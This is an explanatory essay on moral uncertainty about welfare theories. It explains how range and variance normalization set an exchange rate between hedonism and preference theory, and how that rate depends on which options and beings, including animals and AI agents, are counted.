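# Range and variance normalization of welfare theories, and how the result depends on the option set

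## Why do hedonism and preference theory need an exchange rate?

A welfare theory is an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry does. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. According to preference theory, often called desire-satisfaction theory, satisfied preferences make a life better and frustrated preferences make it worse. According to objective list theories, goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

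Someone who finds both hedonism and preference theory plausible needs an exchange rate to compare them, because hedonism measures welfare in pleasure, preference theory measures it in satisfied preferences, and neither provides a way to convert one into the other. Range normalization and variance normalization are two statistical methods for setting that rate. Both give each theory the same spread of value over a set of options, so the rate depends on which options are in the set. This dependence becomes awkward when animals and AI agents are added to a set that contained only humans.

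### Where the two theories disagree

Hedonism and preference theory usually agree about what is good for a person, because people mostly want what they enjoy and enjoy getting what they want. The theories disagree when someone wants a thing that will hurt. Suppose Nora's late husband deceived her for years, and her brother Tom has found the letters that prove it. Nora has always said she would want to know about such a thing, however painful. If Tom burns the letters, she will go on remembering a happy marriage. Hedonism implies that he should burn them, since the truth would make her miserable and she would feel no worse for not knowing it. Preference theory gives him a strong reason to show them to her, because she wants the truth more than she wants comfort.

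Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, made a similar point using a desire not to be deceived. If only states of mind matter, a deception that the victim never discovers does no harm, but if the desire itself matters, it does. Parfit also discussed Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to a confused euphoria. Preference-Hedonism, a version of hedonism that Parfit described, implies that Freud chose well, because it counts one state of mind as better than another if the person prefers it. Plainer hedonism, which counts only how pleasant or painful a state is, implies that he chose badly, and this is the version that needs converting into preferences.

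Hedonism and preference theory both face problem cases, which is one reason to be unsure between them. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked for life, without their knowing they were on it. Many people would refuse to plug in, although hedonism seems to recommend it. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure by caring about things other than pleasure, so the reluctance may be useful even if it is mistaken. Derek Parfit's problem case for preference theory is a drug that gives no pleasure but produces an intense craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy at once. If welfare is the sum of satisfied preferences, getting someone addicted makes them better off. Parfit's remedy was to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, but then a monk who has never seen the world outside the monastery may count as best off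 staying there, because he cannot picture anything else.

### Weighing theories by credence

Suppose Tom is evenly split. His credence in each theory, meaning his degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. He has three options: he can burn the letters, tell Nora the outline of what happened, or show her everything. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule for such situations. Each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The decision-maker multiplies an option's choice-worthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. That total is the option's expected choice-worthiness. If only Nora's welfare is at stake, the calculation might look like this, with numbers that are purely illustrative:

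| Option | Hedonism (credence 0.5) | Preference theory (credence 0.5) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the letters | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Tell her the outline | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| Show her everything | 20 | 8 | 14 |

Burning the letters wins narrowly.

Tom could instead follow his favourite theory, the one he thinks most likely, which has the advantage of requiring no conversion between units. But MacAskill and his co-authors argue that the result then depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Tom's credence is 0.6 in hedonism and 0.4 in preference theory, so he burns the letters. He then learns that Bentham graded pleasures by intensity and duration, while Mill added quality, and he splits his 0.6 evenly between these two versions of hedonism. Preference theory is now his favourite and he must show Nora everything, although he has not changed his mind about whether pleasure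 or preference matters. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the favourite-theory approach, answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But then most people's credence is spread over a great many slightly different theories, and the favourite may hold only 2 percent of it.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should, by default, treat doubt about value the way we standardly treat doubt about facts, by weighting each possibility by its probability. A person may refuse to eat chicken because she is unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether her doubt concerns the facts about chickens or the moral meaning of "person". It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide.

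Brian Weatherson disputes this for welfare in particular. He describes Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art would not move Bob, but he gives a small credence to the view that beauty benefits people even when they are unmoved by it. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks past. MacAskill and colleagues reply that visiting a gallery always takes time that could be spent on something else. They change the example so that Bob has two equally long and easy routes home, one of which passes beautiful buildings. Their reply looks right, since it does seem sensible for Bob to take the route with the buildings.

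### Why the choice of unit changes the verdict

The combined ranking in the table depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose somebody multiplies every number in preference theory by 1,000, so that burning the letters scores 3,000, telling the outline 6,000 and showing everything 8,000. Showing everything is still best and burning still worst. The relative sizes of the gaps are also unchanged, so on either set of numbers, telling Nora the outline is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the whole truth and a 40 percent chance of never knowing. Yet expected choice-worthiness is now 1,515 for burning the letters, 3,013 for the outline and 4,010 for showing everything, which reverses the combined ranking.

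Numbers of this kind form an interval scale, on which only the ratios between differences are meaningful. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, gives an equally good representation of the same theory, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Adding a constant doesn't affect Tom's decision, because it changes every option's total by the same amount, but multiplying can. If he has a 50 percent credence in preference theory, multiplying its numbers by 1,000 has the same effect on his decision as raising that credence to about 99.9 percent.

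This is the problem of comparing value across theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* illustrates it with one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory has a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each gives one of them no value in itself. Averaging the two theories' values is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Tom's two theories have the same problem, because hedonism gives a satisfied preference no value apart from the pleasure it brings, and preference theory gives a pleasure no value unless somebody wants it.

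Economists face a version of this problem when they compare welfare between people. They turned from pleasure to preferences partly because choices can be observed, whereas feelings are hard to measure and harder to compare across people. An economist can construct an interval scale of utility from one person's choices, including choices between gambles. But the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so the scales alone cannot settle whether Ann would gain more from a holiday than Ben would. The unit matters only when somebody compares or adds numbers from two scales. As Parfit noted, it makes no difference to the result when we add up one person's satisfied desires, provided that the strengths of those desires are comparable.

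What Tom lacks is an exchange rate: the number of hedonic units that equal one preference unit. His table treated the rate as 1 without any argument. Using the numbers in the table, he should burn the letters if the rate is below 4/3, tell Nora the outline if it lies between 4/3 and 3, and show her everything if it is above 3. (Once a rate is in place, rewriting the numbers is harmless. If the preference numbers grow by a factor of 1,000, the rate shrinks by the same factor.)

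Tom might get a rate from his own views about a mixed theory, on which pleasure and satisfied preferences both count. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man, Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure or accomplishment or both have value, but is certain how he would weigh them if both did. It seems reasonable for Abel to carry that weighting over to the theories on which only one of them counts. They also describe Beth, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable even if both had value, so she has no weighting to carry over. Many people are probably closer to Beth than to Abel when it comes to pleasure and preference, or have only a vague sense of the weighting.

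Tom might instead look for a case on which hedonism and preference theory agree. A headache is bad on both, because it hurts and because the sufferer wants it gone. If it lowers welfare by 10 hedonic units and 5 preference units, the rate is 2 hedonic units per preference unit. But a dull week might lower welfare by 40 hedonic units and, for someone who does not much mind boredom, only 5 preference units, which makes the rate 8. Neither theory gives a reason to use the headache rather than the dull week as the standard.

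MacAskill and colleagues found the same problem in a more similar pair of theories: utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. Matching the two on the value of nine more years of life gives a conversion rate nearly twice as high for people aged 64 as for people aged 16.

Some philosophers conclude that value is never comparable across theories, but Tom still has to decide what to do with the letters. He can use the statistical methods to set an exchange rate from the spread of each theory's values over a set of options, without making any judgement about headaches or dull weeks.

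### Beings that may have only one of the two goods

The exchange rate hardly matters for most choices about people, because both theories usually favor the same option, which then comes out ahead at any rate. Nora's case is unusual because her pleasure and her preferences favor different options, and even there the rate could affect the choice only among a limited range of outcomes. The rate matters much more when a choice involves beings that may have one kind of good and little or none of the other.

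An animal may feel a great deal while having few complex preferences, such as plans or wishes about its life as a whole. An affectless AI agent, meaning one that feels nothing, may pursue goals over long periods. The evidence for these possibilities is a separate matter. Suppose that a donor can spend the same sum on a person, a hen or an affectless agent, and has a credence of 0.5 in each theory. The figures are again illustrative, and the last three columns give expected choice-worthiness in hedonic units.

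| Who benefits | Hedonic gain | Preference gain | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 1 | Rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hen | 16 | 2 | 8.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Affectless agent | 0 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

At an exchange rate of 0.5 the money should go to the hen, at a rate of 1 to the person, and at a rate of 2 to the agent. The ranking at 0.5 is the reverse of the ranking at 2, even though the donor's credences and the facts about each being are the same at every rate.

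The table assumes that the same welfare theories apply to all three beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most common view, but some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued for one account for humans and another for other animals. On such a view, a single exchange rate might not cover all the rows. The table also assumes that a being without feelings can have welfare. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI agents built on language models may have desires but probably lack pleasure, if pleasure depends on how experience feels. If pleasure instead consists in desiring one's experiences, as other theorists hold, these agents might have both. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) starts from the opposing view, sentientism, which holds that a being that cannot feel has no moral standing. On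 that view, the agent's 16 units would not count morally.

The median expert surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) put the chance that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience at 10 percent. Even with a credence that small, the exchange rate between hedonism and preference theory matters. At a low rate the agent's claims count for almost nothing, while at a high enough rate they outweigh everything in the hen's favour, however small the donor's initial credence.

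Much depends on where the exchange rate comes from. If we set it by the spread of each theory's values over a set of options, we have to decide which options to include. The set could be Tom's three options, every choice a human might face, or every choice that affects any being with welfare. We also have to consider what follows if a different set gives a different rate.

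## How do range and variance normalization set the rate?

Range and variance normalization differ only in how they measure the spread of a theory's scores across the options. In both, the decision-maker lists the options, scores each one on both theories, and measures each theory's spread. She divides each score by its theory's spread, so that the two sets of scores vary by the same amount, then weights the results by her credences and adds them up.

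### A worked example

Suppose Nora has a free summer and wants to spend it in whatever way is best for her. She has four options, with illustrative scores:

| Option | Hedonism | Preference theory |
|---|---|---|
| a. Stay at home and fight a dispute with the neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| b. Take a beach holiday | 10 | 4 |
| c. Finish writing the family history | 4 | 10 |
| d. Go on the walking trip that she and Tom have planned for years | 10 | 10 |

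She would enjoy the beach but doesn't much care about going. The family history matters a great deal to her, though most of the work is tedious. We weight each option equally when we measure the spread.

The range is the best score minus the worst, which is 10 on both theories. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Hedonism's scores have a mean of 6, so the four options lie 6 below it, 4 above, 2 below and 4 above. The squares are 36, 16, 4 and 16, which average 18. Preference theory has the same variance because it gives the options the same four scores in a different order. To give the theories equal variance, we divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, about 4.24 here.

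In their version of the recipe, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord subtract the mean before dividing, which produces z-scores. They note that subtracting the mean is optional because it cannot change the ranking.

Nora has a credence of 0.6 in preference theory and 0.4 in hedonism. The walking trip is at least as good as everything else on both theories, so she should go on it at any exchange rate. But suppose Tom breaks his ankle, and she has to choose between the beach and the family history. After division by 4.24, the beach scores 2.36 on hedonism and 0.94 on preference theory, and the family history scores the reverse. The beach's total is 0.4 × 2.36 + 0.6 × 0.94, or about 1.51. The family history's total is 0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 2.36, or about 1.79, so she should stay in and write. (Dropping the cancelled trip from the set would not change the rate here, since the remaining scores are again the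 same numbers in a different order.)

The exchange rate is implicit in those divisions. Let H and P be an option's scores on hedonism and preference theory, S_H and S_P the spreads of the two theories, and p the credence in preference theory. The option's total is then

(1 − p) × H / S_H + p × P / S_P

Multiplying every option's total by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so we can multiply by S_H, which gives

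(1 − p) × H + p × (S_H / S_P) × P

This total is in hedonic units, and in it one preference unit counts for S_H / S_P hedonic units. So the formula is:

exchange rate = spread of hedonism / spread of preference theory

A larger spread in hedonism's scores makes each preference unit worth more hedonic units. If hedonism's scores range over 100 units and preference theory's over 5, equalizing the ranges makes 5 preference units worth 100 hedonic units, so each is worth 20.

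For Nora the rate is 10/10 under range normalization and 4.24/4.24 under variance normalization, so it is 1 either way. At her credences, the beach comes to 6.4 hedonic units and the family history to 7.6, and the family history wins whenever the rate is above 2/3. If her credence in preference theory were only 0.4, the family history would win only at a rate above 3/2, so she should go to the beach.

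Tom can also apply the recipe to the letters. His three options scored 30, 26 and 20 on hedonism and 3, 6 and 8 on preference theory. The ranges are 10 and 5, and the standard deviations are about 4.11 and 2.05, so both methods give a rate of 2 hedonism points per preference point. If he splits his credence evenly between the theories, telling Nora the outline scores 19, while burning the letters and showing her everything each score 18. Changing the unit of the preference scores would no longer affect the verdict, because their spread would change by the same factor. But the verdict now depends on which options Tom counts.

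### When range and variance give different rates

The two methods give the same rate in both of these examples, but this isn't always so. Suppose the scores for a, b, c and d are 0, 5, 5 and 10 on hedonism and 0, 0, 10 and 10 on preference theory. Both ranges are still 10, so range normalization gives a rate of 1. But hedonism's standard deviation is about 3.54 and preference theory's is 5, so variance normalization gives a rate of about 0.71. The standard deviations differ because two options fall in the middle of hedonism's scale, while all four fall at the ends of preference theory's. The ranges are equal because they depend only on the best and worst options.

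The theories do not conflict over these four options, so the difference between the rates matters only when Nora applies them to another choice. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each theory and can gain either 8 hedonic units or 10 preference units. At a rate of 1 she should take the preference units, but at 0.71 they are worth only about 7.1 hedonic units, so she should take the hedonic units.

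With four equally weighted options and equal ranges, the variance-based rate can be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.41. For a given range, a theory's standard deviation is smallest when every option except the best and the worst is exactly halfway between them, and largest when half the options are at each end. The possible gap between the variance-based and range-based rates grows with the number of options. With a hundred, the variance-based rate can be anywhere from 0.14 to about 7.1 when the range-based rate is 1. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal when one theory gives most options middling scores and the other sorts them into good and bad.

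### From the zero-one rule to variance normalization

Economists used range normalization to compare people before philosophers used it to compare theories. Their zero-one rule gives each person's best alternative a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, explains how choices between gambles determine the utilities in between. In the first example, Nora would be indifferent between the beach holiday and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the walking trip and a 60 percent chance of the neighbours' dispute, so the beach has a utility of 0.4 for her. If Tom has a utility of 0.3 in some situation, the rule implies that his preferences are less well satisfied than hers would be at the beach.

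The rule goes back at least to work by Isbell in 1959, and economists still work with it. Relative utilitarianism is the view that society should rank outcomes by the sum of utilities on the zero-one scale. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from a few simple conditions, as several economists had done since 1998. Their main condition is that society should be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. If someone's chance of her best outcome rises from 30 to 50 percent, with her worst outcome as the alternative, she gains 0.2, and so does anyone else whose chances change in the same way. Karni and Weymark treat one person's 0.2 as equal to another's as a normative judgement. This means treating people as though they had the same capacity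 for well-being, even if they do not.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen doubted that the zero-one rule had any special claim to fairness, because other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set each person's worst alternative at 0 and make the utilities of all their alternatives add up to 1. With n alternatives, everyone's mean is then 1/n, so the distance between the worst alternative and the average is the same for everybody.

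Daniel Hausman reached the zero-one rule in 1995 without appealing to fairness. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he considered the view that a person's welfare is just the extent to which the world matches their preferences. Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Anyone who thinks Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's must be relying on some other idea of welfare, such as how bad she feels, because neither has any preference satisfaction to compare. The same goes for the top. So if their preferences have a best point, a worst point and a meaningful scale in between, there is only one correct way to compare them. The scale has to cover everything a person has conceived of, with the awkward result that someone who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than a less imaginative person in the same situation.

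Hausman did not recommend the zero-one rule. He thought its comparisons were ethically implausible and concluded that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction. Sevilla objects that if John is depressed in the situation he most prefers, and someone else is happy in the one they most prefer, the rule implies that the two are equally well off. Weintraub, in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputed Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She added that his standard for rejecting a conception of well-being, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

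Even if Hausman was right about people, his argument does not set a rate between hedonism and preference theory. It depends on measuring Ira and Jill by the same thing, so that being at the bottom means the same for both. The bottom of hedonism's scale is extreme pain, and the bottom of preference theory's scale is complete frustration of one's preferences. Neither theory implies that these are equally bad.

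Normalizing theories also has different consequences from normalizing individuals. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one reader objected that, under the zero-one rule, moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best is as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. Normalizing theories does not have this implication, because it multiplies all of a theory's scores by the same number. If a hen's relief from pain scores 16 on hedonism and a person's scores 10, the ratio is still 16 to 10 after normalization.

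Lockhart (2000), in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, applied the idea to moral theories as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, the decision-maker treats each theory's best available action as equally right, and each theory's worst available action as equally right. If a theory rates all the actions the same, she counts them all as maximally right on that theory. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with three options that score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another. Someone with equal credence in both theories who took these numbers at face value would choose the third option, which has an expected score of 50 against 49.5 for the second. On Lockhart's principle, the second theory's scores shrink to 0, 9 and 10, and the second option has the highest expected score, with 9 against 5 for each of the others. That seems right,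 because the second option is nearly the best on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues compare Lockhart's principle to range voting, in which every voter scores each candidate on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Lockhart himself expected critics to call the principle ad hoc, and answered that it resembles counting everybody's vote equally in an election, however strongly they feel. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, was not persuaded, and asked why we should equalize the distance from best to worst rather than, for example, the distance from best to average. Sen had made much the same objection in the case of people.

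Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, accepted that nobody had justified the choice of range. They compared the three existing proposals, which they called range, max-mean and mean-min, and three of their own. The table applies all six to the example in which hedonism scores the options 0, 5, 5 and 10 and preference theory scores them 0, 0, 10 and 10.

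| Method | What it makes equal across theories | Hedonism | Preference theory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Max-mean | Best score minus average | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean-min | Average score minus worst | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean (standard deviations shown) | 3.54 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
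| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | 5 | 6.67 | 0.75 |

The three newer methods all make a preference unit worth less than a hedonic unit here, because they are all sensitive to how preference theory's scores cluster at the extremes. Max-mean and mean-min agree with range in this example only because each theory's scores are symmetrical. Suppose hedonism gave three options a score of 10 and one a score of 0, while preference theory gave one option 10 and three 0. Max-mean would then set the rate at 1/3 and mean-min would set it at 3, whereas the other four methods would all give 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rejected max-mean and mean-min because of cases like this. The two patterns are mirror images, and there seems to be no reason to give one more weight.

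All six methods need an exception for a theory that scores every option the same, because they would otherwise divide by a spread of zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a theory's scores as they are. This cannot affect the decision, because the theory is indifferent among the options, but it leaves no exchange rate for that set of options. After two formal arguments about what it means to give theories equal influence, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the six.

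### What an exchange rate of 2 would mean

Suppose Tom accepts the rate of 2 that he got from the spread of his options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims such a rate could serve, but do not commit to any of them.

The most ambitious aim of normalization is to state how the theories really compare. On this reading, one preference unit matters as much as two hedonic units because that rate gives the two theories equal spread. MacAskill and colleagues argue against all such accounts, which they call structural because the comparison depends only on the pattern of a theory's scores, not on what the theory is about.

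One of their objections concerns two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. The example has three possible worlds: one with no sentient creatures, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. If only humans count, these worlds might be worth 0, 100 and 100. If animals count half as much as humans, they are worth 0, 100 and 500. It seems natural that the two theories agree about the value of the 100 humans. But range normalization shrinks the second set of numbers to 0, 20 and 100. Somebody who came to believe that animals matter would also have to believe that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

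Another objection returns to Abel, who knows how he would weigh pleasure against accomplishment if both had value. Suppose that, on the mixed view, the most pleasant option provides pleasure worth 100 and the option with the most accomplishment provides accomplishment worth 200. Abel would naturally keep those values when he considers the theories on which only one of the two goods counts. But range normalization gives the two theories the same range, which halves the value of accomplishment relative to pleasure. If the theories really compared this way, Abel would be making a mistake, and it's hard to see what the mistake is. The objection applies directly to hedonism and preference theory, because a person could have equally firm views about how to weigh pleasure against satisfied preferences. I think these objections are strong, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they disagree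 among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

A more modest aim is to give each theory a fair influence on decisions, whatever the true comparison may be. Economists and philosophers sometimes imagine a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so much stronger than everyone else's that maximizing total utility always favors him. Someone might accept that his preferences are that strong and still scale them down before adding, because it seems unfair for one person to have so much influence. Similarly, suppose Tom became convinced that the true rate was 500. A credence of only 1 percent in preference theory would then give a preference unit about five times the weight of a hedonic unit. Without changing his mind about the true rate, he could use a normalized rate for decisions, so that a theory he nearly rules out does not determine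 most of them. It is disputed whether a theory can have a claim to fair treatment, as a person can.

The remaining aim is to put theories on a usable scale when there is no true comparison between them. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization, which they call variance voting, only for this case. Where a real comparison exists, they would use that instead. Variance normalization would suit somebody like Beth, who has no weighting of pleasure against accomplishment to carry over. She has no rate to discover but still has to choose, and giving the theories equal spread lets her do so without relying on an arbitrary unit.

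Using a rate of this kind can lead to bad sequences of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson now criticizes the favourite-theory approach that he and Torpman had defended. He argues that over a sequence of choices it can prescribe a course that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices and is worse on every theory in which the person has any credence. The problem also affects other approaches that avoid real comparisons between theories, including variance normalization. This is a serious drawback for Beth, who adopted a scale so that she could make sensible decisions without a true comparison.

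The aim also affects how much it matters if the rate changes with the option set. If the rate is meant to capture how hedonism and preference theory really compare, it cannot consistently be 2 for one set of options and 5 for another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a method avoids this inconsistency if it makes no claim about the true comparison. A decision-maker who only wants fair influence or a usable scale can therefore accept different rates for different sets without contradicting herself, but she still needs a reason to use one set rather than another.

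## Why should equal spread count as fair?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify equalizing the spread of theories' scores, rather than something else about them, by the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which a person has equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over her decisions. MacAskill and colleagues add that a theory's influence across a wide variety of decisions should depend only on the credence in it. The principle also helps answer the charge that the choice of method is arbitrary, because we can ask which method comes closest to giving theories equal say.

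### Why influence should follow credence

The motive for giving theories equal say is neutrality about which one is correct. If someone is very confident in a theory, whichever it is, her decision rule should not regularly recommend acts that are terrible on that theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show how this can go wrong by imagining a decision-maker with 99.9999 percent credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001 percent in a near-absolutist view on which one may lie only to provide a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives.

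The natural way to compare the two views is to suppose that they agree about the value of saving a life, and that the near-absolutist view adds a reason not to lie that is worth 10^100 lives. Multiplied by her one-in-a-million credence in that view, the reason is still worth 10^94 lives. So she should refuse to lie even to save everyone on Earth, about 10^10 people, because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false.

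Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 percent chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right-hand room because of a theory with 1 percent credence.

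Szabo and colleagues then define fanaticism formally. A rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any theories and any actions, one can add new theories with at most that much total credence that alone settle the ranking of the actions. They prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness is fanatical at every level, however small, because the new theories' scores for the actions can always be made to differ by enough to outweigh the original theories.

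Their proof assumes that the theories already share a scale. Normalization blocks this route to fanaticism because dividing by the spread cancels any such enlargement. With range normalization, for example, the robot would enter the left room.

### What goes wrong with range normalization

Equalizing ranges removes the most extreme cases of fanaticism, but it can still give an unlikely theory far too much influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 1 percent credence in an absolutist moral theory and 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. Under the utilitarian theory, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying.

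Suppose a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, so that the utilitarian scores have a range of twenty billion. Suppose the lie would save four people, for a gain of 4. On the absolutist theory, lying is as wrong as anything can be, so the gap between lying and not lying spans the theory's entire range. After range normalization, the reason not to lie has a weight of 0.01 × 1. The reason to lie has a weight of 0.99 × 4/20,000,000,000, or about 0.0000000002. Sophie must therefore let her family die. On these numbers, she could lie only to save more than about 200 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that she should not lie even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent.

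Range normalization is flawed because it sets each theory's scale using only the best and worst options. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, so choices between its top and bottom are very common. On the utilitarian theory, most options lie close together, and choices between the extremes are very rare. Equal ranges therefore give the absolutist theory much more influence over ordinary choices.

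The same could happen with welfare. A simple preference theory might count each preference as either satisfied or frustrated, while hedonism has many degrees of pleasure and pain, with extreme agony at one end. Range normalization would then favour preference theory in everyday choices.

Variance normalization does better because it takes every option into account. It brings the absolutist theory's two levels closer together relative to the utilitarian extremes. But whether it allows Sophie to lie depends on how rare those extremes are. If half of all options break an absolute rule, lying scores 2 standard deviations lower than not lying on the absolutist theory, or 0.02 lower after weighting by her credence. Saving four people is worth 0.99 × 4 divided by the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores, so she should lie only if that standard deviation is below 198.

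Variance squares the distances, so rare extremes count heavily. If one option in a million involved ten billion lives, those options alone would make the standard deviation about ten million. The standard deviation can stay below 198 only if such options make up fewer than about four in 10^16. The mean absolute deviation from the median doesn't square the distances, so equalizing it would let her lie as long as such options made up fewer than about two in a hundred million. Sophie's case is therefore a strong objection to range normalization but weaker support for variance normalization in particular. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that intuitions about cases cannot decide between variance and the two other new methods, so they turn to formal arguments.

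### Influence as distance from indifference

One formal argument starts with a theory that scores every option the same, and so has no influence on decisions. If we multiply any other theory's scores by 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, the gaps between its scores shrink towards zero, and so does its influence. This suggests measuring a theory's influence by how far its scores are from all being equal.

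With two options, A and B, each theory is a point on a graph, with A's score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Theories that score A and B equally lie on the diagonal line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues plot three theories, at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). The shortest path from each theory to the diagonal meets it at a right angle, at the point where both options have the theory's average score. The three paths are about 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12 units long, respectively.

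To give the theories equal influence, we move each point along its path until all three are equally far from the diagonal. This widens the gap between the scores of the nearly indifferent theory, which scored the options at 3 and 4, and narrows the gap for the other two. Each theory keeps its average score and its ranking of the options.

The same works for any finite number of options, with one dimension of the graph for each. The Euclidean distance from a theory to the nearest indifferent theory is the square root of the sum of its squared deviations from the mean. The standard deviation uses their average instead of their sum, so with n options the distance is the standard deviation multiplied by √n. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the distance and the standard deviation as equal, but this doesn't affect the result, because √n is the same for every theory scored on the same options.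 Equalizing the distances is therefore the same as equalizing the variances.

But there are other ways to measure distance. We could add up the sizes of the differences between a theory's scores and those of the nearest indifferent theory, like measuring a walk along a city's grid of streets. Or we could count only the largest difference. The table shows all three measures for the earlier example, in which hedonism scores four options 0, 5, 5 and 10 and preference theory scores them 0, 0, 10 and 10.

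| Measure of distance | Hedonism | Preference theory | Exchange rate | Method it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 7.07 | 10 | 0.71 | Variance |
| Sum of the differences | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest difference | 5 | 5 | 1 | Range |

Someone who accepts the idea of distance from indifference still has to choose between these measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct and that this argument alone does not establish variance normalization. The argument rules out methods that compare the average with only the best or only the worst option, but it leaves infinitely many others, including range.

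They note in favour of Euclidean distance that it is the only one of these measures that treats all directions in the space equally. Fairness plausibly requires that relabelling the options makes no difference, and all three measures meet that requirement. Treating all directions equally also means that distances stay the same when we rotate the whole space, which mixes the scores of different options together. That is mathematically convenient, but it has no obvious meaning for someone choosing between a beach holiday and a family history, so it isn't clear why it should matter for decisions.

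### Influence as voting power

The other formal argument borrows the idea of voting power from the study of elections. A voter's power is the probability that her vote will decide the result, assuming that all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. If all credences were multiples of 10 percent, we could treat each 10 percent as one voter and ask that all ten have the same power. To cover credences of any size, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine ever larger electorates. They ask how much a tiny bit of extra credence in a theory would affect a person's choice when we do not know how the rest of her credence is divided.

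Suppose the rest of her credence favours A or B by some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount in either direction equally likely. We then shift 1 percent of her credence to a theory on which A is better than B by 10. This changes her choice only if B was ahead by less than about 0.1, which has a probability of about 0.05 percent. If A were better by 20, the probability would double. A theory's chance of being decisive is proportional to the gap between the options, so theories have equal chances if the average gap between two options is the same for each. This supports equalizing that average, which is called the mean absolute difference.

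Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the probability of changing the choice by how much better the new choice is according to the theory, because they think the stakes matter too. For a utilitarian, a decision about whether to let a million people die is much more important than one about a pinprick. In the example, doubling the gap from 10 to 20 doubles both factors, so the expected gain is four times as large. Theories then have equal influence when their average squared gap is the same. For two options drawn independently, the average squared gap is twice the variance, so this version supports variance normalization.

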